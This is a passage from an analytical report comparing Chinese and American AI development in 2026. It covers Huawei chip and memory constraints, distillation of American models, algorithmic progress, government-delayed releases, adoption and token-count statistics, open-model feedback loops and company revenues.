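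Memory is the immediate problem. In September, Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20 to 50 per cent more than it had quoted in July, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). It did so because high-bandwidth memory had become more expensive. At the new price, 10,000 cards would cost about $373 million, between $62 million and $124 million more than in July. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent.

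*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that by November, Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM. Smugglers were bringing it into China through Hong Kong and by using decoy processors. The 2024 controls evidently haven't stopped the supply completely, but a chipmaker that can't get enough memory for its own products can't easily expand production.

Memory speed matters because a chip must read the model's active parameters to produce each token. At one byte per parameter, M4's active parameters take up 66 gigabytes. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, should read 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times as fast as the 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). One chip would take about 16 milliseconds to read those 66 gigabytes at the old speed and 7 at the new one. Faster memory also helps when developers divide a large model among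 many chips and answer many users at once, as they do in practice.

Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027. It has also designed its own HBM and will present a paper on it at an engineering conference in February, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A conference paper comes some time before mass production, so the new memory will be of little help to Chinese developers in the months when the American rule starts to affect them.

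China has plenty of electricity and infrastructure, but chip production and software are both bottlenecks, Yao Shunyu of Tencent told AGI-Next. Researchers have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's chips, and someone has to rewrite and tune them for Huawei's. AI may make this easier. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at the frontier on KernelBench, a test of writing fast, low-level programs for chips, according to scaling01. KernelBench covers Nvidia-style chips, so the result is only indirect evidence that K3 could do the same work for Huawei's.

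### Following a proven method

A laboratory looking for a new method spends resources on ideas that fail. If it tries ten equally expensive ideas and one works, a rival that knows which one worked can skip the other nine and spend a tenth as much. The rival also takes less risk because it already knows the idea can work. This helps most when compute is scarce, because a laboratory with little compute has the least room for failed experiments.

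Yao said that once someone had proved a method, Chinese teams were confident of working it out "within a few months or some period of time". The best example is DeepSeek's R1, which came out four months after OpenAI previewed o1. OpenAI had not published a recipe, but by showing that the idea worked, it gave other teams a direction to pursue.

scaling01 found a broader pattern on the Artificial Analysis index, where the scores of the leading Chinese developers had risen faster than those of American ones since some time between August and October 2025. One possible explanation is that the index runs only from 0 to 100, so progress slows near the top. But the pattern remained after a correction for this. scaling01 thought that catching up might simply be easier than advancing the frontier, but also listed less flattering possibilities. Developers can train for the kinds of task on the index,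 and the comparison picked out Moonshot and Zhipu, the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest.

The index overstates the trend. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap widened in the second half of 2025 before it narrowed in the summer of 2026. Following the leaders seems to help Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier, but it may not bring them closer each year.

If the gap stays small because others follow the leaders, it should widen when the leaders change their method and narrow once others have worked out the new one. At its smallest, the gap would be the time it takes others to notice an advance, reproduce it and release a model. The record roughly fits this pattern. The shortest lag in Epoch's data to the end of 2025 was four months, and K3's was about the same. The gap could take longer to close in future if the leaders hid more of their work.

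### Distillation

A follower can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the strictest form, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. This normally requires access to the teacher's inner workings, which the makers of closed models don't provide. Chinese developers can use a looser form that needs only an ordinary account:

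1. Choose questions on which the student is weak.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the result of a calculation.
4. Train the student on the rest.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's own answers, which gives the student feedback without supplying text to imitate. scaling01 counts this as distillation too.

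Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

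A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly. The American company provides the computing power to answer a hard question, and the Chinese developer can reuse the answer indefinitely.

American complaints concern much larger operations. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Constantin reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot that month. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is valuable because it shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

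If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of output, they would total 46 billion tokens. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a 30-trillion-token pretraining run, too little to replace pretraining, but it would be a very large collection of worked examples for post-training. Even at Fable's July price of $50 per million output tokens, it would cost only $2.3 million. Paying people to write as much expert material would cost far more.

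Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side replied that distillation was a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against real theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

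The Chinese defence of distillation is right about the technique but doesn't address the complaint, which is about taking a model's answers on a huge scale against the seller's terms. Beijing also has an economic reason to defend distillation, which it encourages in official documents as a way to make small, cheap models for factories. It doesn't tell companies in those documents to distil American models.

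The same US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because American companies can restore their lead by protecting their models if distillation is the main cause, and Chinese developers deserve most of the credit if it is a minor one.

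Moonshot had little time to distil Claude Fable 5, because Kimi K3 came out 37 days after it and Fable was unavailable for about half of that time. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers late in post-training, but K3's lead over Fable in web-page design is unlikely to have come mainly from them. Distilling older Claude models could also have improved K3 a good deal.

Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is late partly because of these safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. If the safeguards slowed both companies, distillation must have been contributing to their progress. But Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 in November, and it scored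 10 points higher than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months, but no published evidence supports a more exact estimate.

The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

### Algorithmic progress

Developers also improve models by finding better designs, training procedures and data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that such algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in ability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation these models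 took.

Under the H100 assumptions above, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations. That is a large cluster, but companies outside the United States could assemble one too. If frontier models need no more than this, a Chinese developer's main handicap is in the experiments before the final training run, rather than the run itself. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

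Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, and a claim that larger training runs were driving progress would have supported that goal better, which makes Kaplan's account more credible. His account also changes the case for the controls, since they would work mainly by slowing discovery.

The clearest sign of faster discovery is the record of base models' pretraining loss that OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of 50 per cent, its loss would be 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. At 60 per cent, the loss would be 0.51.

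In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown. A competitor still improving at the old rate would need about seven months to match one month of OpenAI's recent progress. The figures cover only one company and one kind of text, so the lead in general ability may not grow nearly that fast.

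Whether such gains widen the gap depends on how quickly they reach other laboratories, and published ones spread easily. At AGI-Next, Yang Zhilin said that Moonshot had doubled its token efficiency with a training method called Muon, so its models learned as much from half the data. He also described a technique for keeping a trillion-parameter model stable during training and a new design that ran six to ten times faster on long tasks. American developers could read about all of this and download Moonshot's models to study them.

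Less knowledge flows from American developers to Chinese ones. OpenAI's loss record shows that its models improved but not how, and outsiders had not known even roughly how much compute Anthropic used. Employees who change jobs carry some knowledge with them. Distillation transfers some of a model's skills but does not reveal the pretraining method that produced them. Chinese openness and American secrecy therefore probably help American developers keep their lead, because they can combine their own discoveries with their rivals'.

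The autumn's rankings fit this account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all ahead of every Chinese developer by December, so the improvement in American models was not confined to one company. Perhaps ideas spread faster among neighbouring laboratories in California than they do to Beijing, in which case Chinese developers may soon learn the same methods, as they did with reasoning models. Or perhaps all three companies had enough compute to find similar improvements on their own, in which case Chinese developers may know what to look for but lack the chips to find it.

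### Release dates

Published estimates of the gap compare models by the date people could first use them, and in 2026 those dates increasingly depended on safety tests and the US government. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine a leading model for up to 30 days before its release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

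Zhipu released GLM-5.2 during those 19 days, when customers could not compare it with Fable 5 for themselves. This may have made the Chinese model look closer to the frontier than it was. The withdrawal would not have affected an index that kept Fable's score and original release date.

Withholding a finished model has a more lasting effect, but it changes the gap in points sooner than the gap in months. In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 had seemed to catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their best models, and presumed that GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 had already finished training. Both scored about 166 when they first appeared on Epoch's index. If they had been out in July, K3 would have trailed by about 9 points instead of 5.

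The lag in months would have stayed the same, since an older American model had already passed K3's score in March. But the delay will shorten a later measurement, because when a Chinese model reaches 166, analysts will count from the American models' release, not from when they were ready. If a government review had held them up for 30 days, the measured gap would be a month shorter than the real gap between the laboratories, provided that the Chinese developer released its own model as soon as it was ready.

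OpenAI has also held models back on its own initiative. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as its safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Its next model of that class, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

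The hold probably made the American lead look smaller in October and its growth in November look more sudden. It cannot explain all of that growth, because the model that took first place, Claude Fable 5.2, came from Anthropic.

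## Which country puts AI to wider use

A country whose best models trail by several months could still gain more from AI if its people and companies used it better. Jeffrey Ding, who criticised Anthropic's predictions of rapid change, has a theory of how this can happen, and Chinese policy follows similar reasoning. But the evidence on use is much weaker than the evidence on models. The most popular statistics count the work computers do, which is a poor guide to how many people benefit.

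### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding defines a general-purpose technology by three features: it keeps improving, it has uses in many industries, and its benefits depend on further inventions in those industries. Electricity, for example, raised productivity much more once owners had reorganised their factories around it. How much a country gains therefore depends on how many of its companies make such changes, and inventing the technology doesn't ensure that they will.

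Ding's main historical case is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914. In his account, the American economy grew faster than Britain's or Germany's because Americans used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, even though they did not dominate the period's most important inventions in fields such as electricity and chemicals. In a South China Morning Post interview, partly reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), he adds that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States had spread it most widely by 1970. He calls the contest over AI a "diffusion marathon" that will last decades.

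A country with weaker models could gain more by using them more widely. Suppose, hypothetically, that the best models raise a company's output by 20 per cent and slightly older ones by 15 per cent, and that all companies are the same size. A country that uses the best models in 10 per cent of its companies gains 2 per cent overall, while one that uses the older models in 40 per cent gains 6 per cent. The result could be reversed if the older models couldn't do the most valuable work, so frontier models can still matter under this theory.

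Ding thinks skills largely determine how far a technology spreads. He told Kuo, who hosts the Sinica podcast, that the important institutions are those that train a wide base of engineers to work with the technology. He limits his claim to long-run economic growth. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said the claim had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security.

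By this standard, Ding doubted that China was doing well. In 2018 over 85 per cent of American companies used cloud computing, more than twice the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese companies had started using data-based predictions to improve their operations. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and American companies and universities co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as their Chinese counterparts. Ding also thought censorship would slow the spread of models that can write about anything. He acknowledged that mobile payments and high-speed rail had spread quickly in China but considered them exceptions.

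Most of these figures predate ChatGPT, and the cloud may matter less now that companies can run open models on their own machines. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* reports that many Chinese companies prefer to do so. Public attitudes also favour adoption in China. Gordon reports that in an October 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 87 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans. But fitting a model to a company's records and procedures still takes engineers, so Ding's point about skills remains important.

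### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI Plus programme, which made the spread of AI an explicit goal. The programme covers science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The State Council wants the "penetration" of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

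The 70 per cent target did not specify what counts as penetration. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people own a phone with a built-in AI assistant, 40 have tried the assistant and 10 use it every day. Penetration could then be 80, 40 or 10 per cent. A target based on ownership is the easiest to meet, because manufacturers can put an assistant in every new phone whether or not the owner ever opens it. Chinese policy emphasises building AI into phones, cars, robots and glasses, as BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, points out. Officials could therefore meet the target without AI having changed much about how people work.

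Ministries and local governments use the programme to create demand for AI, as Harvard researcher Hao Chen describes in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. In December 2025, eight ministries issued targets for AI in manufacturing, down to individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles. Local governments pass on this guidance, state-backed investors fund companies that make applications, and large manufacturers such as BYD agree to try the products. Governments also subsidise access to models, and some local governments subsidise "one-person companies" that build agents.

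*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), written a month before the State Council set its targets, describes AI Plus as a "rallying cry" that made it easier for officials to mobilise resources. Liaoning province, for instance, said it would have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. State-owned companies and local governments were leading the adoption of DeepSeek's models, while venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year.

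Singer and Sheehan do not estimate how much of the demand for DeepSeek's models came from the state. That share matters because officials may adopt AI to attract investment or to show Beijing that they are competent. ThePrint questions how deeply local governments, state companies and hospitals have adopted DeepSeek. Counts of adopters do not distinguish a hospital that installed a model to please provincial officials from one whose doctors rely on it every day.

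State-driven demand can still be useful if it trains engineers and pays for early mistakes, but it can also leave a country with equipment it doesn't need. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, but in mid-2025 data centres there were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, according to Luong. By June 2026 computing facilities across China were running at 71.4 per cent, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). The two figures cover different areas, but they suggest that much of the idle capacity was eventually used.

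Rapid adoption may also provoke resistance. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that it could speed up social unrest as well as growth. Chen adds that local officials have little reason to worry about workers who lose their jobs to AI. The leading AI cities depend on migrants who usually lack local household registration, and officials there have no formal political responsibility for them.

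### How many people and companies use AI

China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind the United States in AI use. It reports that 602 million people in China, or 42.8 per cent of the population, used a generative AI product in the six months to December 2025. A survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in November 2025 found that 54.6 per cent of working-age adults in the United States used generative AI.

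But only the Chinese percentage is based on a population that includes children and pensioners. China has roughly 965 million people aged 15 to 64. If all 602 million users were in that age group, they would make up 62 per cent of it. The true share must be lower, since some users are younger or older, but it could be above or below the American figure.

Microsoft used the same method for both countries and found that 16.3 per cent of working-age people in China and 28.3 per cent in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. This is a better comparison in principle, but Luong notes that Microsoft's data on China are less complete. The percentages imply about 157 million users in China and 62 million in the United States. China could therefore have a smaller share of people using AI and still be what Microsoft's researchers called "the world's largest AI market".

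Microsoft's estimate implies about a quarter as many Chinese users as the other count, 602 million. Someone who asked a chatbot one question in October is included in that count but may not meet Microsoft's definition of an active user.

The share of China's population using generative AI rose by 25 percentage points in 2025, while the American share rose by about 10. This supports Kai-Fu Lee's 2024 forecast that AI would spread faster in China, although China started from a much lower level.

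Daily use is a stricter measure. In early November 2026, Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao Work had more than 8 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). Even if nobody used both, 18 million people would be 3 per cent of the 602 million. The total is higher because many others use ordinary chatbots at work, but probably far fewer people depend on AI at work than have tried it.

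American AI products get far more website visits than Chinese ones. ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025 and DeepSeek had 451 million, according to figures Luong cites from AICPB, a Chinese ranking firm. China led in agents, where Nano AI, from Zhou Hongyi's company 360, had 189 million visits and the leading American agent had 13.5 million. But website visits are a poor measure of how much either country uses AI, because they leave out phone apps and include users worldwide. Some Chinese professionals also use ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, according to Sinocities.

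On this evidence, a larger share of Americans probably used AI regularly at the end of 2025, while China probably had more users in total. It is harder to say which country's companies use AI more. Xinhua reports that, according to China's industry ministry, over 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue above 20 million yuan (about $3 million) use AI. That figure covers more than language models, since the ministry's examples include cameras that find tiny defects. It also leaves out small manufacturers and all service companies, so it isn't comparable with a figure for American business as a whole.

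International surveys suggest that companies find AI easier to try than to use well. In a November 2025 McKinsey survey, about 90 per cent of companies worldwide were experimenting with AI, but fewer than 10 per cent had deployed it throughout the organisation. McKinsey's China chief said Chinese companies were the most active adopters of AI but struggled to create value from it, according to Caixin Global's *McKinsey's China chief explains why some businesses haven't reaped the benefits* (2026). PwC (2026) surveyed 1,217 companies worldwide and found that 20 per cent of them had captured 74 per cent of the economic gains from AI.

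The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* covers mainland China and Hong Kong, but its sample is just over 100 executives, and 44 per cent of the companies have more than 5,000 employees. It therefore provides little evidence about the businesses Ding cares most about, which are small and medium-sized ones in places such as Qinghai or Iowa.

Citigroup estimated that AI might already be saving Chinese respondents about 30 minutes a day, and the whole economy about 1.8 per cent. However, it used people's trust in AI's answers as a proxy for the time they saved, so the half-hour figure is a guess. Citigroup found little effect on jobs so far.

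### What token counts measure

Chinese officials prefer to count the tokens that AI models process each day. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, called this count a key indicator of the value AI creates, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). The table adds two later figures from 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026).

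| Date | Tokens a day in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | Gordon |
| Early 2025 | Over 1 trillion | CnTechPost |
| Late 2025 | Over 30 trillion | Luong |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | CnTechPost |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | CnTechPost |
| June 2026, official monitoring | 175 trillion | 观察者网 |
| June 2026, broader definition | 500 trillion | 观察者网 |

AI use in China has clearly grown enormously, but these figures don't form a consistent series. The 2025 total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens averages 58 trillion a day, which is hard to reconcile with little more than 30 trillion a day late in the year. The June 2026 count is nearly three times as high under the broader definition.

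ByteDance's Doubao was processing over 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). ByteDance and the government were probably counting different things, because otherwise Doubao would account for 86 per cent of the government's national total, leaving only 20 trillion for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and all other providers.

Even a consistent token count would be a poor measure of how many people use AI. 观察者网 estimates that an ordinary question and answer takes about 1,000 tokens, while a coding agent can use 7 million in a day, as many as 7,000 such exchanges. A 90-second episode of an AI-made drama takes 5 to 10 million tokens.

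Doubao had about 100 million daily users in February. If they had generated all 120 trillion daily tokens themselves, each would have used 1.2 million, equivalent to asking 1,200 questions. Agents and business customers presumably account for most of the total.

Token counts also don't always rise with the amount of useful work, since an agent that fails and starts again uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try. They can leave out work done on companies' own machines. Many of the professionals who spoke to Sinocities said their employers banned putting private company data into cloud AI systems, whether Chinese or American.

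Luong warns that the Chinese figures aren't comparable with American data on tokens. They are good evidence of growth within China, but not that China uses more AI than the United States.

OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers rent models from many companies, counts the use of Chinese and American models together. Chinese models' share of the tokens processed there rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 61.5 per cent in July 2026, according to 观察者网. In the last full week of November, Chinese models processed 165.9 trillion tokens and American models 13.9 trillion, a ratio of 11.9 to one, as 宋 (2026) calculated in *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*.

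This ratio covers only the nine models on OpenRouter's chart. The platform processed 252 trillion tokens that week, so 72 trillion went to other models. If all of those were American, the ratio would fall to 1.9 to one. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 alone processed 100 trillion tokens, about 40 per cent of the platform's total.

OpenRouter's figures are good evidence that many developers choose cheap Chinese models when they can easily switch. But an American programmer who uses DeepSeek adds to the Chinese total, so the figures don't show which country uses AI more. 观察者网 says they mainly reflect the preferences of independent developers. Large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in them. OpenRouter is also fairly small. Its 252 trillion tokens a week come to 36 trillion a day, less than a third of Doubao's daily volume in March.

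### The first loop: open models

Luong argues that wide use could help China make up for its weaker position at the frontier, through two feedback loops. In one, a Chinese developer publishes a model, other developers adapt it, and what they learn improves the next generation of models, which more people then use. The commission's job is to alert Congress to risks from China, so it has some reason to emphasise the threat. But Luong also reports that American companies lead in most applications and that data on their use are poor.

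Open weights have helped Chinese models spread. In August 2025 Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and by the end of the year developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. China's industry ministry now says Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide.

That is more than the number of people in the world, so downloads don't measure users. One company can download the same model many times, and a derivative may be only a compressed copy or a combination of two existing models. These counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and provide it to thousands of employees. The Wire China also notes that the reach of models that users can download and adapt is hard to measure.

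There is some evidence that adapting open models leads to better ones, and open models evidently save other developers a lot of work. ByteDance's small video-captioning model, built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. DeepSeek made a 32-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen that it says can beat OpenAI's o1-mini.

It is less clear how much the original developer learns from this use. The developer of a closed model may learn more from each user because it can study the requests that reach its servers, where its terms allow, while Alibaba can't see what people do with a copy of Qwen on their own computers. Open developers can learn from published adaptations, but so can their American rivals. Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly with Qwen, according to Gordon.

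If the first loop were strong, Chinese models should have gained on American ones as more developers used them. Chinese models led in use on OpenRouter for 31 weeks in a row, from the end of April to the end of November 2026. During that time, the gap in ability narrowed and then widened again. The loop may take longer to work, or Chinese models might have fallen further behind without it, but there is no clear sign yet that it outweighs the American advantages in compute and research.

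The loop also requires developers to keep publishing their best models, but Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max. The heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Asia Society's account of the July AI conference in Shanghai. But the Chinese government was reportedly considering restricting exports of advanced models.

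### The second loop: data from industry

In Luong's second loop, companies use AI in factories and improve their models with the data they collect there. The improved models can then do more work. In one factory in Guangdong, data from high-definition cameras helped AI improve quality inspection. This reduced equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

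An inspection system like this can run on a small model and ordinary hardware, so Luong argues that American chip controls do little to stop the second loop, even if they slow the training of frontier models. This is a good argument about factories, and it gives some support to Zhou Hongyi's case for specialised models, since a model can check parts for scratches without being able to do advanced mathematics.

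Chinese industry uses AI and produces data. By August 2026 China had more than 126,000 "high-quality" datasets with a total volume of 1,815 petabytes, 89 per cent more than in March, according to *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (陈, 2026). That is an average of about 14 terabytes per dataset. But volume is a poor guide to usefulness, because hours of nearly identical production-line video take up a lot of space and may teach a model very little.

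The data must also reach someone who can train a model on them. Many companies keep their data to themselves, and Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data. Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu, wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". A factory can use its records to improve its own inspection system, but other factories and developers of general models may gain nothing.

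Beijing is trying to change this with public data platforms and accounting rules that let companies list data as an asset. The accounting rules give companies a reason to collect and value data, but may also make them less willing to give it away.

Robots could eventually make industrial data more important. Chen says today's leading models learned mainly from text, while a factory robot must judge distances and predict how objects will move. Robot hands are also less dexterous than human hands. Several Chinese companies have each made more than 1,000 humanoid robots, but Chen thinks solving these problems could take five to ten years. Data from real factories might help, and the Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have already published datasets that others can use.

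American companies have a similar loop in software, where they can learn from the successes and failures of coding tools. The website of GitHub Copilot, an American coding assistant, had 304 million visits in December 2025, compared with under 2 million for Baidu's Comate. China's advantage is in factories, where the loop still seems to work mostly inside individual companies. The evidence for a national advantage would be stronger if a model trained on data from many factories did better in a new factory than a model trained only on the new factory's data. Luong gives no example of this.

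## Who earns money from applications, and whether they need the best model

Zhou Hongyi, Kai-Fu Lee and Robin Li thought Chinese companies could build successful businesses on applications more easily than on models. Revenue is the most direct test of that claim, though it doesn't measure how much customers gain. A factory can cut its repair bill with an AI inspection system even if the system's maker earns nothing. So far, makers' results are poor for software sold within China, and better for software sold abroad and for hardware.

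### Customers who don't pay

In the summer of 2025, TMTPost's venture capital desk spent a month interviewing 12 independent developers, five moderators of AI communities and seven investors, and published the results that August. Nearly everyone began by complaining that Chinese customers don't like paying for software.

TMTPost also collected figures from earlier industry reports. Consumers in North America were three to four times more willing to pay than those in China, and the average North American company spent nearly ten times as much a year on procurement. Annual recurring revenue at the leading AI companies was five to a hundred times higher in North America. That range is too wide to give a useful estimate of the revenue gap, but North America was ahead on all three measures.

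TMTPost reported that one developer's team in China built an agent that attracted tens of thousands of users within a month. Fewer than ten subscribed, or at most about one in 2,000. A foreign product with essentially the same functions earned millions of dollars within three months. TMTPost named neither product, so readers can't rule out that the foreign one had better marketing or worked better.

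Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, is a stronger example. It earned over $100 million a year, more than 70 per cent of it from abroad. Another developer said the general view was that companies should launch overseas because launching at home was "a loss-making endeavor".

TMTPost gives several causes. Chinese consumers grew up with smartphones and "super-apps", which offer many services in one place for free, so they see little reason to buy a separate program. Low wages make labour-saving software less valuable to companies. A tool that saves an employee two hours a month is worth $100 to a company that pays $50 an hour and $20 to one that pays $10. Many Chinese companies also keep poor digital records, and connecting an AI tool to them can cost more than the tool saves.

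Some people in the industry blame a lack of respect for intellectual property instead. TMTPost rejects this, and its own explanation is more useful because it can be used to predict where sales should improve. Companies can digitise their records within a few years, but wages and habits change more slowly.

TMTPost's inquiry contains at least one serious error. It put Chinese AI funding in the first half of 2025 at 597 billion yuan, or about $82 billion. Matt Sheehan, who has studied the AI Plus programme, checked the figure in a comment under ChinAI's *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups* and found that the CB Insights report TMTPost cited gave only $1.9 billion. Another data firm, ITJuzi, counted about $6.3 billion up to late September. The error doesn't affect what the developers said about their customers, but it is a reason to treat the article's other totals with caution.

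Some founders have left China. Manus, which launched a popular AI agent in 2025, moved its registration to Singapore, and Meta bought it late that year for roughly $2 billion. Gordon reports that by April 2026 Beijing had barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country. Manus is good evidence that Chinese founders can build an application people want, but weaker evidence that China can keep the proceeds.

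### Revenue in 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax published their first half-year accounts as listed companies in August 2026. Zhipu's revenue was 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier. Osawa's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half* converts this to $142 million. MiniMax's revenue was $117 million, nearly four times as much as a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026).

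Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 63 times that of the two Chinese companies combined. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Subtracting the third quarter leaves about $16.3 billion for the first half. The companies' reported growth rates imply that the ratio was about 20 to one in the first half of 2025, so by this measure Anthropic's lead grew much larger in the year when Chinese models were getting the most attention.

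The summer of 2026 went better for the Chinese companies. The most recent figures are for annualised revenue, which scales up a recent month or so of sales to a full year. Zhipu multiplied its August revenue by 12, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription revenue, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). Yang's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on what Moonshot told investors. OpenAI's August figure comes from Fortune (2026), which warns that OpenAI and Anthropic may count revenue differently.

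| Company | Date in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of September | About $71 billion | Ehsan |
| Anthropic | End of October | About $81 billion | Ehsan |
| OpenAI | August | Over $40 billion | Fortune |
| Zhipu | Early July | $1 billion | Huxiu |
| Zhipu | August | $1.6 billion | Huxiu |
| Moonshot | June | $0.3 billion | Yang |
| Moonshot | August | Over $1 billion | Yang |
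| MiniMax | August | $0.8 billion | Caixin |

On these figures, Anthropic's revenue was about 30 times that of Zhipu and MiniMax combined by the end of the summer, down from 63 times in the first half. One strong month can inflate an annualised figure, so the ratio may not last. Anthropic warned investors that its growth would slow, possibly sharply.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). A $70 billion figure that circulated in September included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figures do, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). Counting sales this way therefore adds $20 billion to OpenAI's figure, which is several times the annualised revenue of the three Chinese companies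 combined.

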